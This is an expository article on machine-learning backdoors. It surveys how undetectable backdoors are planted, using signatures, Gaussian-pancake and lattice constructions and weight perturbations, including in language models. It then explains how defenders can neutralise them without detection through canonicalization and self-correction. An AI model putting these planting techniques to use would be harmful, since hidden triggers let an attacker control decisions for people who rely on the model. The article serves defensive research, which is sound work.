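# Removing backdoors from machine learning models without detecting them

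## What a backdoor is and why it may be impossible to find

A machine learning model is a program that computes its answers using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model fits a set of examples. Training a good model takes data, computing power and expertise, so many organisations buy models from specialist firms or download them from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one. Whoever trained the model may have planted a backdoor, which is a hidden property that makes the model give attacker-chosen outputs on some inputs while its average accuracy stays good. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that activates the backdoor. The defender is whoever receives a suspect model, which may or may not contain a backdoor, and wants to use it safely.

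For years, researchers tried to defend against backdoors by searching for them. One group would propose a way to hide backdoors and another a way to find them, but neither could prove that its method would keep working. In 2022, cryptographers proved that no efficient search can find certain backdoors. Defenders might still be able to make a suspect model harmless without finding out whether it contains a backdoor.

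The ground truth is the real relation between inputs and labels, which the attacker cannot change. The population loss of a model h is its average error on inputs drawn from the real distribution, E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where y is the true label of x and ℓ measures how far the prediction h(x) is from y. A defender can estimate the population loss by testing the model on fresh labelled examples, but a model with low population loss can still have a backdoor. If triggers make up one in a million naturally occurring inputs, being wrong on all of them lowers the model's accuracy by only one millionth.

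### A tax office buys a model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, hires a company named Eve to build a model that screens tax filings for fraud. A human auditor examines the filings the model flags, and the rest go through unread. The model is right on 90% of filings drawn at random, and the IRS can confirm this itself.

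Eve could still have cheated in at least two ways. The model might contain a secret whitelist of people whose filings always pass, and perhaps a blacklist of people it sends to audit. Or Eve might run a tax evasion service. For every possible filing, some small change would make the model pass it, such as shortening "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." Only Eve has the secret key needed to find the right change, so evaders pay her to apply it.

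The service is worse than the whitelist. A whitelist affects a fixed set of people, so an investigator who somehow obtained the list would know everyone it affects. The service can turn any filing into a trigger on demand, so blocking known triggers doesn't prevent new ones.

Faced with Eve's model, the tax office could want several things, and it matters which:

- It could want to know whether the model contains a backdoor at all.
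- It could want to know whether one particular filing is a trigger. This is runtime detection.
- It could want a trustworthy verdict on that filing, and not care about either question.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. The office could prove that Eve planted a backdoor without learning which filings came from her customers. It could also get a trustworthy verdict on a filing without learning whether anyone had tampered with the filing or the model. The impossibility proofs apply only to the first task.

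### What "undetectable" means

The difficulty of detecting a backdoor depends on what the defender can see. With black-box access, the defender can choose the model's inputs but see only its outputs. With white-box access, the defender can also see the model's weights or code.

Suppose a test labels models "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is the difference between the probability that it labels a backdoored model "backdoored" and the probability that it gives an honestly trained model the same label. Blind guessing has advantage 0 and a perfect test has advantage 1. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the attacker's keys, and an advantage is negligible if it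 shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in that length. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that read every weight.

A stronger notion of undetectability puts no limit on the test's computing time. Honest training and backdoored training each involve random choices, so each yields a probability distribution over models. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, max |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E. No test of a single model can have an advantage greater than the distance between the honest and backdoored distributions, however long it runs.

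Under all these definitions, a backdoored model is undetectable relative to a particular honest method of producing models, and the choice of method matters.

### Planting a backdoor with a signature

The black-box construction in the 2022 paper works for any classifier. In a simplified version, the attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups, picks a secret string of n bits, and adds a small circuit to the model. For each group, the circuit checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even and compares the result with the corresponding secret bit. If all n results match, the circuit overrides the model's answer. A given input passes all n checks by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. However, anyone who reads the circuit or collects enough triggers can learn the secret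 string and use the backdoor too.

A digital signature scheme fixes this. It has a private signing key and a public verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature on a message. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even if it can first obtain signatures on many other messages it selects. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of cryptography already depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

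1. The attacker takes an honestly trained model h, whose inputs are strings of d bits, and generates a signing key and a verification key.
2. The attacker treats each input as three parts, (w, y, σ). The part w is the bulk of the input, y is a single bit, and σ is a block of n bits, the length of one signature.
3. The attacker builds a new model around h. On input (w, y, σ), the new model checks whether σ is a valid signature of (w, y). If it is valid, the model outputs +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1. Otherwise it outputs whatever h outputs.
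4. To use the backdoor, the attacker keeps w, sets y to the verdict wanted, signs (w, y) with the signing key, and writes the signature into σ. At most n + 1 bits of the input change.

In the tax case, σ could be placed in details that no auditor would examine closely, such as spellings or the last digits of an amount.

The new model differs from h only on inputs that carry a valid signature, and a tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input. So every query that an efficient tester can make returns exactly what h would return, except with negligible probability. The population loss stays the same for the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the construction is non-replicable, which means that seeing examples of triggers does not help anyone make new ones, so an evader who buys ten doctored filings from Eve cannot use them to produce an eleventh.

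This backdoor is much weaker against a defender who can read the model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the verification logic stays explicit in the weights, where white-box inspection easily finds it. The defender could then detect triggers by running the same signature check on every incoming filing and setting aside those that pass, even though they could never make a trigger themselves.

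### When the defender reads every weight

The 2022 paper also gives white-box undetectable backdoors, but only for two simple kinds of network. The main kind is the random Fourier feature network, which has a single hidden layer. Its i-th feature is cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where gᵢ is a vector of random Gaussian numbers, bᵢ is a random shift and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of gᵢ with the input x. Training leaves the gᵢ unchanged and only chooses how to weight the features in a final sum, whose sign is the predicted class.

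The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Each gᵢ would normally be drawn from an ordinary Gaussian distribution. The attacker instead picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ lies very close to a half-integer such as 3½. Adding k to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which flips the sign of every feature. The final sum therefore changes sign and the predicted class flips, whatever weights the training chose, provided the input was not too close to the decision boundary. Because k changes few coordinates, the triggered input stays close to the original.

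The doctored vectors look like a round Gaussian cloud from most directions, but along k they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Telling it from a true Gaussian without knowing k is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Encryption standards designed to survive quantum computers rely on such problems being hard. A client can therefore supply the data, fix the training algorithm and demand a proof that the trainer ran it correctly, and still receive a backdoored model, unless the client also controls the random numbers.

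The second network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The attacker slightly raises the variance of the random weights along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is the sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem, which computer scientists also believe is hard.

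These theorems are strong, but they apply only to simple models. Neither construction covers networks that adjust all their layers during training, as deep networks do. The Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and recover k.

Carrying out the attack takes no special skill with cryptographic software. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built all of it with numpy and scipy, two standard numerical libraries for Python, which is evidence that the attack is more than theoretical. They compared the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models, varying how many coordinates the key touches, and found no detectable difference. This adds little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because they ran only a handful of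 statistical tests and did not try to reproduce the hardness reduction, which covers all efficient tests.

### Deep networks

Kalavasis and colleagues took the step to deep networks in 2024. They planted white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that makes a program's code unintelligible without changing what the program computes. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this technique is far from practical, and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. Their own construction needs no obfuscation. It holds against tests with unlimited computing time, for networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

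- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix A that compresses n numbers into a smaller number m, and training leaves A alone.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz: a small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in what leaves them, and the reverse.
- Inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, as pixel values are.

The attacker picks a random vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws each row of A from a Gaussian distribution restricted to vectors whose inner product with z is tiny. Az is then almost zero, so for any input x, A(x + z) is almost equal to Ax and the network gives nearly the same output for both inputs. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no efficient algorithm without access to z can find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

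This attacker gets distant inputs that the model treats as the same, whereas Eve gets neighbouring inputs that it treats as different. The attacker benefits only when x and x + z should get different answers. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that such pairs can still produce false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. They also argue that the 2022 Fourier construction gives the key holder no real advantage, because an efficient attacker without the key can do at least as well.

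The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound goes to zero slowly as the compression grows. Ignoring constants, it is 0.1 for a hundredfold compression and 0.01 for a ten-thousandfold compression. A better proof could not improve the bound by much, because a test that adds up the squared entries of A already achieves an advantage of order √(m/n). Forcing each row of A to be nearly perpendicular to z lowers that row's expected sum of squares by about one, so the sum over the whole matrix falls by about m, while its typical random fluctuation is √(2mn). "Statistically undetectable" here means that no test does much better than this weak one, not that the advantage is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

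*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, which, like most networks in use, do not have a frozen random first layer. The attack adds a sparse secret signal to the weights of the final, fully connected layers, hides it under Gaussian noise, and computes a small image perturbation that activates the signal. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works) was 99.5% for a plain convolutional network, 93.5% for the deeper ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a small Vision Transformer. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate more in some configurations than in others.

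Their proof reduces detection to sparse PCA, but it compares the backdoored weights with the original weights plus Gaussian noise, not with the original weights alone. Eggen and colleagues object that no ordinary training process produces such noisy weights. Choudhary and colleagues reply that, under a condition on how confidently the classifier decides, the noisy model computes the same function as the original, so a sound detector ought to accept it as clean. That is a fair reply, but a defender might still succeed by rejecting all noisy models or by using a copy of the original. The backdoored models also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, which a buyer who knew the original's score might well notice.

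Eggen and colleagues do not use the added noise. They amplify a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, and demonstrate the attack on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable. So for the networks that people deploy, no theorem yet rules out telling a backdoored model from an untouched one produced by ordinary training. Existing detectors still perform poorly, and proofs since 2022 have increasingly favoured the attacker.

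### Backdoors that enter through labels

All the constructions so far give the attacker control of the weights or of the random numbers in training, but many real attackers could only slip mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (October 2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker cannot obtain the protection that a signature scheme gives.

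An attacker who installs a backdoor through labels starts with a rule, V, that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker draws a set of inputs, labels each according to V, and trains a model whose backdoor fires when V holds. This training procedure is by definition a learning algorithm for V, because it takes examples labelled by V and returns something that agrees with V on new inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and observe when the resulting model's backdoor fires, which gives the defender a copy of V with the same error rates that the attacker achieved. So if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no attacker can install V through labels, even with a secret key, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

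Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made V as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

The proof does not conflict with the undetectability theorems, because it excludes backdoors that an attacker writes into the weights or the training randomness. The need for "equally many labelled examples" is a more serious limit. The attacker knows V and can easily label examples, but the defender has to find real triggers, recognise them as triggers, and collect enough of them to be representative. White-box access does not provide these triggers, and an attacker can deliberately make them rare or obscure. In the tax case, the office would need a good sample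 of Eve's doctored filings, correctly marked, before it could reconstruct Eve's rule, so it would already have caught many of Eve's customers. Kaneko mentions deliberate attack exercises and the analysis of past incidents as sources of examples. Software that guesses triggers from the model can also help, though in the experiments more complex rules required more examples.

The theorem also covers only reconstruction. A defender who recovers V can use it for runtime detection by screening inputs. But a defender who has no triggers learns nothing from the theorem about whether the model has a backdoor or how to use the model safely.

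### Washing hands

In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 constructions, compared removing backdoors without detecting them to using hand sanitizer, which works even when people do not know whether their hands are dirty. Goldwasser and colleagues use the comparison in their 2024 paper, noting that washing removes unseen pathogens if they are present and does no harm if they are not. One such method, already in the 2022 paper, averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, but it fails against triggers much larger than the noise.

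Soap works because it destroys microbes without destroying skin. It is not obvious what similar difference could separate a backdoor from the rest of a suspect model, since the attacker may have chosen every weight and the defender cannot tell the good ones from the bad. The attacker did not choose the ground truth, however. What properties would the ground truth need for a defender to remove a backdoor without looking for it and still have an accurate model?

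## Stating what removal means and checking the preconditions

Requiring the cleaned model to answer every trigger correctly is too strict a definition of removal. Eve could have turned any filing into a trigger, so the model would have to be right on every possible filing. Honest models make mistakes too, and the tax office cannot tell those mistakes from ones that Eve arranged. A defender who has never seen a trigger also cannot recover the rule that marks triggers, so the definition should not require that either, although Kaneko treats it as necessary for effective defence.

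Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead define removal by how much influence the attacker keeps. Many models have a population loss below a given level ε₀, but they get different inputs wrong. The paper defines a backdoor as any procedure that picks one of these models with malicious intent. This covers the whitelist, the tax evasion service, and attacks that nobody has invented yet. Removing the backdoor means ensuring that the office ends up with essentially the same predictions whichever of these models Eve supplies.

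### The canonical model

Goldwasser and colleagues call this canonicalization. It relies on a canonical distribution, a probability distribution over clean models that does not depend on the suspect model. One candidate is the distribution of models the tax office would get if it did the training itself. Another is the uniform distribution over all models with a population loss of at most ε₁.

A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw fresh labelled examples from the real distribution. It is secure if the following holds, in this order:

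1. For every ground truth in some agreed family,
2. there is a canonical distribution over models such that,
3. for every suspect model with population loss at most ε₀,
4. the distribution of the mitigator's output is close to the canonical distribution, and
5. the output has population loss at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The defender also sets a security parameter s. The permitted distance in step 4 and the failure probability in step 5 are both at most μ(s), which is negligible in s. A larger s requires more computation and reduces the chance of failure.

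The order of the steps matters. If step 3 came before step 2, the canonical distribution could depend on the suspect model. Each model could then serve as its own canonical model, so a mitigator that returned every model unchanged would count as secure. If step 2 came before step 1, a single canonical distribution would have to be accurate for every ground truth in the family, which is impossible when two of them disagree on most inputs.

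Suppose a canonical model would pass a doctored filing with probability p, and "close" in step 4 means a small total variation distance. After mitigation, the filing passes with probability at most p + μ(s), whether Eve put the filer on a whitelist or used a secret key to doctor the address. The outputs for any two accurate suspect models are also within 2μ(s) of each other, so the office gets nearly the same result from Eve as from an honest vendor.

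*Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026), the notes to a lecture at MIT, expresses the same idea with a simulator, a device that cryptographers often use in definitions. The simulator is an algorithm that can draw examples from the real distribution but has no access to the suspect model. A mitigator is secure if there is a simulator such that, for every accurate suspect model and every input x, the mitigator's and simulator's answers on x have nearly the same distribution. If an algorithm without access to Eve's model can imitate the mitigator's answers, those answers depend very little on her choices. The simulator can be slow because nobody has to run it.

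Whether the office should trust the output then depends on two judgements unrelated to Eve. The office must be satisfied with a model drawn from the canonical distribution, which assumes that honest training does not go wrong. It must also choose a measure of closeness that captures everything it cares about in a prediction.

### A whole model or a single answer

A global mitigator produces a clean model. The office runs it once and can then delete Eve's model. A local mitigator takes one input x* and produces a clean prediction for it, so the office keeps Eve's model and queries it several times for each new filing.

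Local mitigation can take far less computation than global mitigation because it computes one value of a function at a time instead of writing down the whole function. But a local mitigator uses fresh random numbers each time, so it may give different answers if the office submits the same filing twice. A global mitigator uses its random numbers once, to select a single fixed model.

Global and local mitigators also differ in what "close to canonical" covers. For a global mitigator, Goldwasser and colleagues compare distributions over entire models, so the comparison includes how a model's answers to different inputs relate to each other. For a local mitigator, they compare the answers one input at a time, but the comparison still holds for every input, including any that the attacker selects.

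### Measuring closeness

Total variation distance gives the strongest of these guarantees because it covers every event, even complicated ones such as "Eve searches the cleaned model for a week and finds a filing that it wrongly passes".

When predictions are real numbers, such as an estimate of the tax a person owes, a defender may accept approximate answers. Goldwasser and colleagues define cutoff loss security, which uses a tolerance δ₀ for the suspect model and a usually larger tolerance δ₁ for the mitigator's output. If the suspect model is off by δ₀ or more on at most a fraction ε of random inputs, then for every input the mitigator must give an answer within δ₁ of the canonical answer, except with probability μ(s).

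An attacker may still have a lot of control over where in that band the answer falls, and can choose the exact point with the 2024 paper's simplest mitigator for linear functions. Suppose δ₁ is $50 and the office audits anyone whose estimated underpayment exceeds $10,000. Eve can still spare a customer whose canonical estimate is $10,030 from an audit, but not one whose canonical estimate is $15,000. A small error can reverse a decision based on a threshold, so the cutoff measure suits uses in which small errors have small consequences.

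Requiring the mitigator to be unbiased removes part of this control, because its expected answer at every input must then equal the canonical answer. Eve can no longer push a customer's estimate down on average, though she may still affect how widely the answers scatter within the band. Unbiasedness helps most when the office adds up many estimates, because independent scatter largely cancels in a total and a consistent bias does not. It helps less for the customer at $10,030, whose single estimate might land on either side of the line.

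A lemma in the same paper shows how to convert cutoff security into a weak form of total variation security by random rounding:

1. Run the cutoff-secure mitigator and obtain an answer y.
2. Choose a grid spacing α = βδ₁, where β is a positive number that the defender picks.
3. Add a random offset, uniform between 0 and α, and round down to a multiple of α.

Suppose δ₁ is $5 and β is 20, so the grid spacing is $100. If y is within $5 of the canonical answer and both are shifted by the same random offset, they round to different values only when a multiple of $100 falls between them, which happens with probability at most 5/100. The rounded answer at every input is therefore within total variation distance 0.05 + μ(s) of the canonical answer after the same rounding. Eve can shift a customer's chance of an audit by at most about five percentage points from its canonical value, even for the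 customer at the threshold.

This reduces accuracy, because the tolerance grows from $5 to $105. In general, the tolerance becomes δ₁(1 + β) and the distance is at most μ(s) + 1/β, so halving Eve's remaining influence roughly doubles the possible error. Reducing that influence to one in a million would take a grid a million times coarser than the original tolerance. The lemma is useful to a defender who can accept larger errors, but it leaves cutoff security far from a negligible total variation distance.

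Goldwasser and colleagues compare their reasoning with the usual argument for differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about people without exposing any individual's data. A differentially private procedure has nearly the same output distribution with or without any one person's record, so that person has little reason to withhold it. Likewise, a secure mitigator has nearly the same output distribution whatever Eve hid in her model, so the office has little reason to fear using it.

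Differential privacy is usually measured by the largest value of ln(P(A)/Q(A)) over all events A, and in practice people often accept a modest constant as the bound. With a bound of 1, an event's probability could rise from 10% to about 27%, whereas a negligible total variation distance would keep it at almost exactly 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore rank the privacy guarantee below their total variation guarantee and above the cutoff one. The defender also faces a larger change here than in differential privacy, where one record among many changes, because Eve may replace the entire model, subject only to the limit on its loss.

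### Why closeness must hold for every supplied model

A weaker definition, requiring only that the models Eve supplies look canonical on average over her random choices, would fail, as the statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues shows. Their attacker's algorithm outputs a network and its secret key z. The network alone looks honestly trained, but undetectability guarantees nothing about the network and key together. The key works because the first layer's matrix sends it almost to zero. In one small trial, with a matrix that compresses 100 numbers into 10, multiplying the matrix by the key gave a vector of length about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms without the key got down only to 0.03.

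Suppose honest training defines the canonical distribution, and a "mitigator" returns Eve's network unchanged. Its output is almost canonical when averaged over all the networks Eve might have sent, but Eve still has the key to the backdoor in the one she did send.

The actual definition excludes this, because step 3 covers each suspect model separately. Once Eve has sent a particular network, returning it unchanged gives that network with certainty, which is nothing like a draw from the whole range of honest networks. A secure mitigator would have to output something close to a fresh canonical draw, which has no connection to z. If A′ is a fresh Gaussian matrix, each entry of A′z is a random number with standard deviation √n, as it would be for any other vector of plus and minus ones fixed in advance. With the planted matrix, the entries of the product were smaller by a factor of about 2^(n/m),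 or around 10³⁰ for a hundredfold compression, and Eve's key would lose that entire advantage.

For these networks, the obvious way to get a fresh draw is to retrain with the defender's own random numbers. The example shows why the definition covers every model, but not that anyone can mitigate this backdoor with few resources.

Elsewhere in learning theory, a guarantee that holds on average is often enough. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) compares many definitions of a stable learning algorithm, which roughly require that the algorithm's output stay close to some reference distribution whatever sample it learns from. Several use the same order as steps 1 and 2, so the reference may depend on the population but not on the sample. One of them, TV-stability, requires the total variation distance to be small only on average over random samples. That is reasonable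 when samples are drawn at random, but an average isn't enough here because Eve chooses her model deliberately.

According to results collected by Moran and colleagues, a class of functions on a countable set of inputs has an accurate TV-stable learning algorithm exactly when it has an accurate one that satisfies an approximate form of differential privacy. These results are about learning algorithms and may not carry over to mitigators.

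### Accuracy can be tested

The guarantee holds only if the suspect model has population loss at most ε₀ and the ground truth belongs to the agreed family.

The defender can check that the loss is within the limit. Goldwasser and colleagues note that about 1/ε₀² fresh labelled examples are enough to estimate the loss, as do Vafa and colleagues. The average of N independent tests typically misses the true loss by no more than about 1/√N, so estimating it to within ε₀ takes roughly 1/ε₀² tests. That is about 10,000 examples for a limit of 1% and about 100 for a limit of 10%. These figures are conservative. The estimate varies less when errors are rare, so a defender who only needs to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2% could manage with a few thousand examples.

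Eve cannot cheat on this test if the examples are fresh, correctly labelled, and outside her control. In the tax case, that means picking filings at random and having human auditors examine each one in full. The office could easily afford a hundred full audits, but ten thousand would be a serious expense. It cannot simply choose the cheaper limit, though, because each mitigator has its own highest tolerable ε₀. Eve's model is wrong on 10% of filings, which might be far too many for the mitigator the office has in mind.

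In principle, the defender loses little by imposing this precondition. A model with high loss carries little information about the ground truth, so it would be of little help even without a backdoor. If a model fails the test, the office can reject it as a bad product without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

### Structure usually has to be assumed

The other precondition is harder to verify. Goldwasser and colleagues don't give a general description of which ground truths allow mitigation. They give mitigators for ground truths close to linear functions, to polynomials, or to Boolean functions made up of a few strong parity patterns. Each case also restricts the input distribution, typically to a uniform one over some simple set, and real tax filings aren't uniformly distributed.

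In some cases the defender could test whether the ground truth belongs to the family. Goldwasser and colleagues cite 2018 work by Weihao Kong and Gregory Valiant that allows this for linear functions under certain conditions. They also suggest that, for some global mitigators, it might be possible to prove that the output can be accurate only if the ground truth belongs to the family. The defender could then infer membership from the cleaned model's accuracy. Without such a proof, high accuracy after mitigation is no evidence of security, since returning Eve's model unchanged also gives high accuracy.

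Outside such cases, the structure of the ground truth is a security assumption, the only one in the definition. The defender assumes nothing about Eve's honesty, her training method or the internals of her model. But if the ground truth lies outside the family, the guarantee no longer holds, and the defender may get no warning.

That is still better than having to trust Eve, because she can change her model in response to any defence she reads about, but she can't change which tax filings are fraudulent. People who use machine learning also make this kind of assumption all the time, for example when they fit a linear model because they believe the relation is roughly linear. If they are wrong about linearity, the model usually performs badly on test data. But a defender who is wrong about the structure might have a model that performs well and in which Eve's backdoor still works.

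### Mitigation must cost less than training again

The office could always throw Eve's model away and train its own. This satisfies the security and accuracy conditions, since the result is a canonical model by construction. A mitigator is therefore worth having only if it is much more efficient than retraining. Vafa and colleagues include this in the definition, requiring mitigation to be significantly more efficient than relearning from fresh samples. Goldwasser and colleagues leave it out of the formal definition but call it crucial. Neither group specifies how much more efficient mitigation must be.

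The only thing a mitigator has that someone training from scratch lacks is Eve's suspect model, so any reduction in work has to come from using it. Someone training from random examples can't choose the inputs, but a mitigator can also query the model on chosen inputs. For some ground truths, a few well-chosen queries are more informative than a vast number of random examples. This advantage disappears when the ground truth has no pattern at all, because the answer on one input then reveals nothing about the answer on any other, and a query is no more informative than a random example.

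Whether a mitigator counts as efficient also depends on which resource is scarce. The tax office needs an audit to get each labelled example but can easily query Eve's model, so a mitigator that needs many queries and few examples would suit it well. The examples used to test accuracy count too. If the office could learn the ground truth from 3,000 examples, it should train its own model rather than use 10,000 to certify that Eve's is 99% accurate.

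### The canonical answer can be wrong

A secure mitigator gives the answer that a canonical model would give, which may be wrong. The accuracy condition is an average over random inputs, so if ε₁ is 10%, the office can get one filing in ten wrong even with a flawless mitigator, and no individual filer is guaranteed a correct verdict. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that Eve cannot influence which filings the office gets wrong. In a rival definition from the same year, Christiano and colleagues require the defender to recover the true function's value on a randomly chosen input.

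The definition also allows ε₁ to be larger than ε₀, so cleaning an honest model can make it less accurate. How much accuracy it loses depends on the mitigator.

Tax evaders could exploit the canonical model's errors as well. The canonical distribution depends on the ground truth and the mitigator, so someone who understood both could work out which fraudulent filings a cleaned model tends to pass. Eve may understand both, but a rival vendor could too, and supplying the office's model doesn't improve her understanding of either.

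## Correcting functions on discrete inputs

The simplest mitigators come from work on faulty software. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld asked how to use a program that computes a function correctly on all but a few unknown inputs. A proof that a program is correct is often far more complex than the program, and spot checks rarely include the input a user cares about. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their two-part solution. A self-tester estimates how often the program errs on random inputs. If the error rate is low enough, a self-corrector uses the program to get the right answer on any input with high probability.

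A procedure C is an ε-self-corrector for a function f if, for every program P that errs on at most a fraction ε of random inputs, C(x) equals f(x) with probability at least 1 − β on every input x. The user chooses β.

This is almost the definition of a secure local mitigator, with the true function as the canonical model. Blum and colleagues had bugs in mind, but their definition covers every program with a low enough error rate, whether the errors came from a programmer's mistakes or from Eve. They also required the corrector's total running time to be within a constant factor of P's, and its own work, excluding calls to P, to take less time than computing f directly.

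### Asking about random inputs instead

Take inputs that are strings of n bits, and add two strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. A function f from such strings to single bits is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Every linear function checks some fixed set of positions and returns 1 if the input has an odd number of ones there. Adding a string r twice changes nothing, so f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r) for every r. A defender who has a suspect model of f and wants the value at x can use this identity:

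1. Draw a random n-bit string r.
2. Query the model on r and on x + r.
3. Add the two answers. The sum is one vote for f(x).
4. Repeat with fresh random strings and take the majority.

As r runs through all possible strings, x + r takes each value exactly once, so both queries are uniformly random whatever x is. Suppose Eve has corrupted 5% of all inputs, chosen as cleverly as she likes, and x is one of them. Each query lands on a corrupted input with probability 5%, so a vote is wrong at most 10% of the time. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states more generally that if a model differs from a linear function on a fraction ε of inputs, one vote is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε at every input. In the 5% example, a majority of 15 votes fails only if at least eight are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. This takes 30 queries and no labelled examples, however long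 the strings are.

Eve can make 10% of the votes on a particular x wrong, but no more. Each vote uses a pair of strings, r and x + r, and is wrong when exactly one of them is corrupted, since two errors cancel. Her best plan is to corrupt one string in as many pairs as she can, which spoils 10% of the pairs.

The method works as long as fewer than a quarter of the inputs are corrupted. At exactly a quarter, no method that only queries the model could succeed. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, and Eve could supply a model that follows one function on half of the inputs where they disagree and the other function on the other half. The model would then differ from each function on a quarter of all inputs, and only labelled examples could show which function was the true one.

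### The general property

This procedure relies on random self-reducibility, the property that a function's value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, give a precise definition. A function f has the property if there are k query rules and a recovery rule such that:

- given any x and a random r, each query rule produces an input that is uniformly random when taken alone, and
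- the recovery rule computes f(x) exactly from x, r and the values of f at those k inputs.

The queries may depend on each other, as r and x + r do. If the model errs on a fraction ε of inputs, all k answers are right with probability at least 1 − kε, and a majority vote works whenever kε is below one half.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced random self-reducibility in the 1980s to show that certain encryption schemes are secure. If an attacker could solve the underlying problem on most inputs, they could use this property to solve it on every input. So if some inputs are hard, typical ones must be hard too. A defender can use the same argument to get right answers on all inputs from Eve's model, which is right on most of them.

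The argument works only if the real inputs are uniformly distributed. If x is a real tax filing written in bits, x + r is a random string that doesn't resemble a real filing. Eve could make her model wrong on all such strings without raising its population loss, so testing its accuracy on real filings wouldn't reveal the errors.

The defender also has to run the model privately. If Eve ran it on her own server, she could add the two queries, recover x and adjust her answers. Erata and colleagues describe instance hiding, an older use of random self-reducibility that deals with a related problem. A weak device sends r to one powerful computer and x + r to another. As long as the two computers can't communicate, neither learns x.

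For forty years, experts had to find these reductions by hand. Erata and colleagues built a program, Bitween, that searches for them by querying a function at related random points and fitting equations to the results. It found reductions for 43 of 80 test functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. The number rose to 64 when a language model proposed new kinds of query. All of these functions have known formulas, though, unlike a task such as detecting tax fraud.

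### Errors that an attacker can place

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce self-correction with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on 15% of its inputs. To compute x + y, the defender draws a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final sum is wrong at most 45% of the time. If the defender repeats this enough times with a new u each time, the majority answer is almost certainly right.

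The example assumes that the errors fall on inputs chosen independently at random, so it would fail against an attacker who could choose where they fall. In the call for x + u, the second number is random but the first is always x. Suppose n is a million, and Eve makes P return an answer that is too large by one whenever the first number in an addition is 7. This affects only one addition in a million, but a defender who wants 7 + y gets the same wrong total in nearly every vote. Randomly placed errors would almost never cluster like this, and very nearly 15% of the million additions that start with 7 would be wrong.

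Vafa and colleagues' example of a faulty calculator has a similar weakness. The user computes (x + r) + (y − r) for many random values of r and takes the most common result. Changing r changes both numbers but not their total. If the calculator is wrong on exactly those sums that come to 100, it is almost always right on random inputs, but it is wrong for every r when the user wants 60 + 40.

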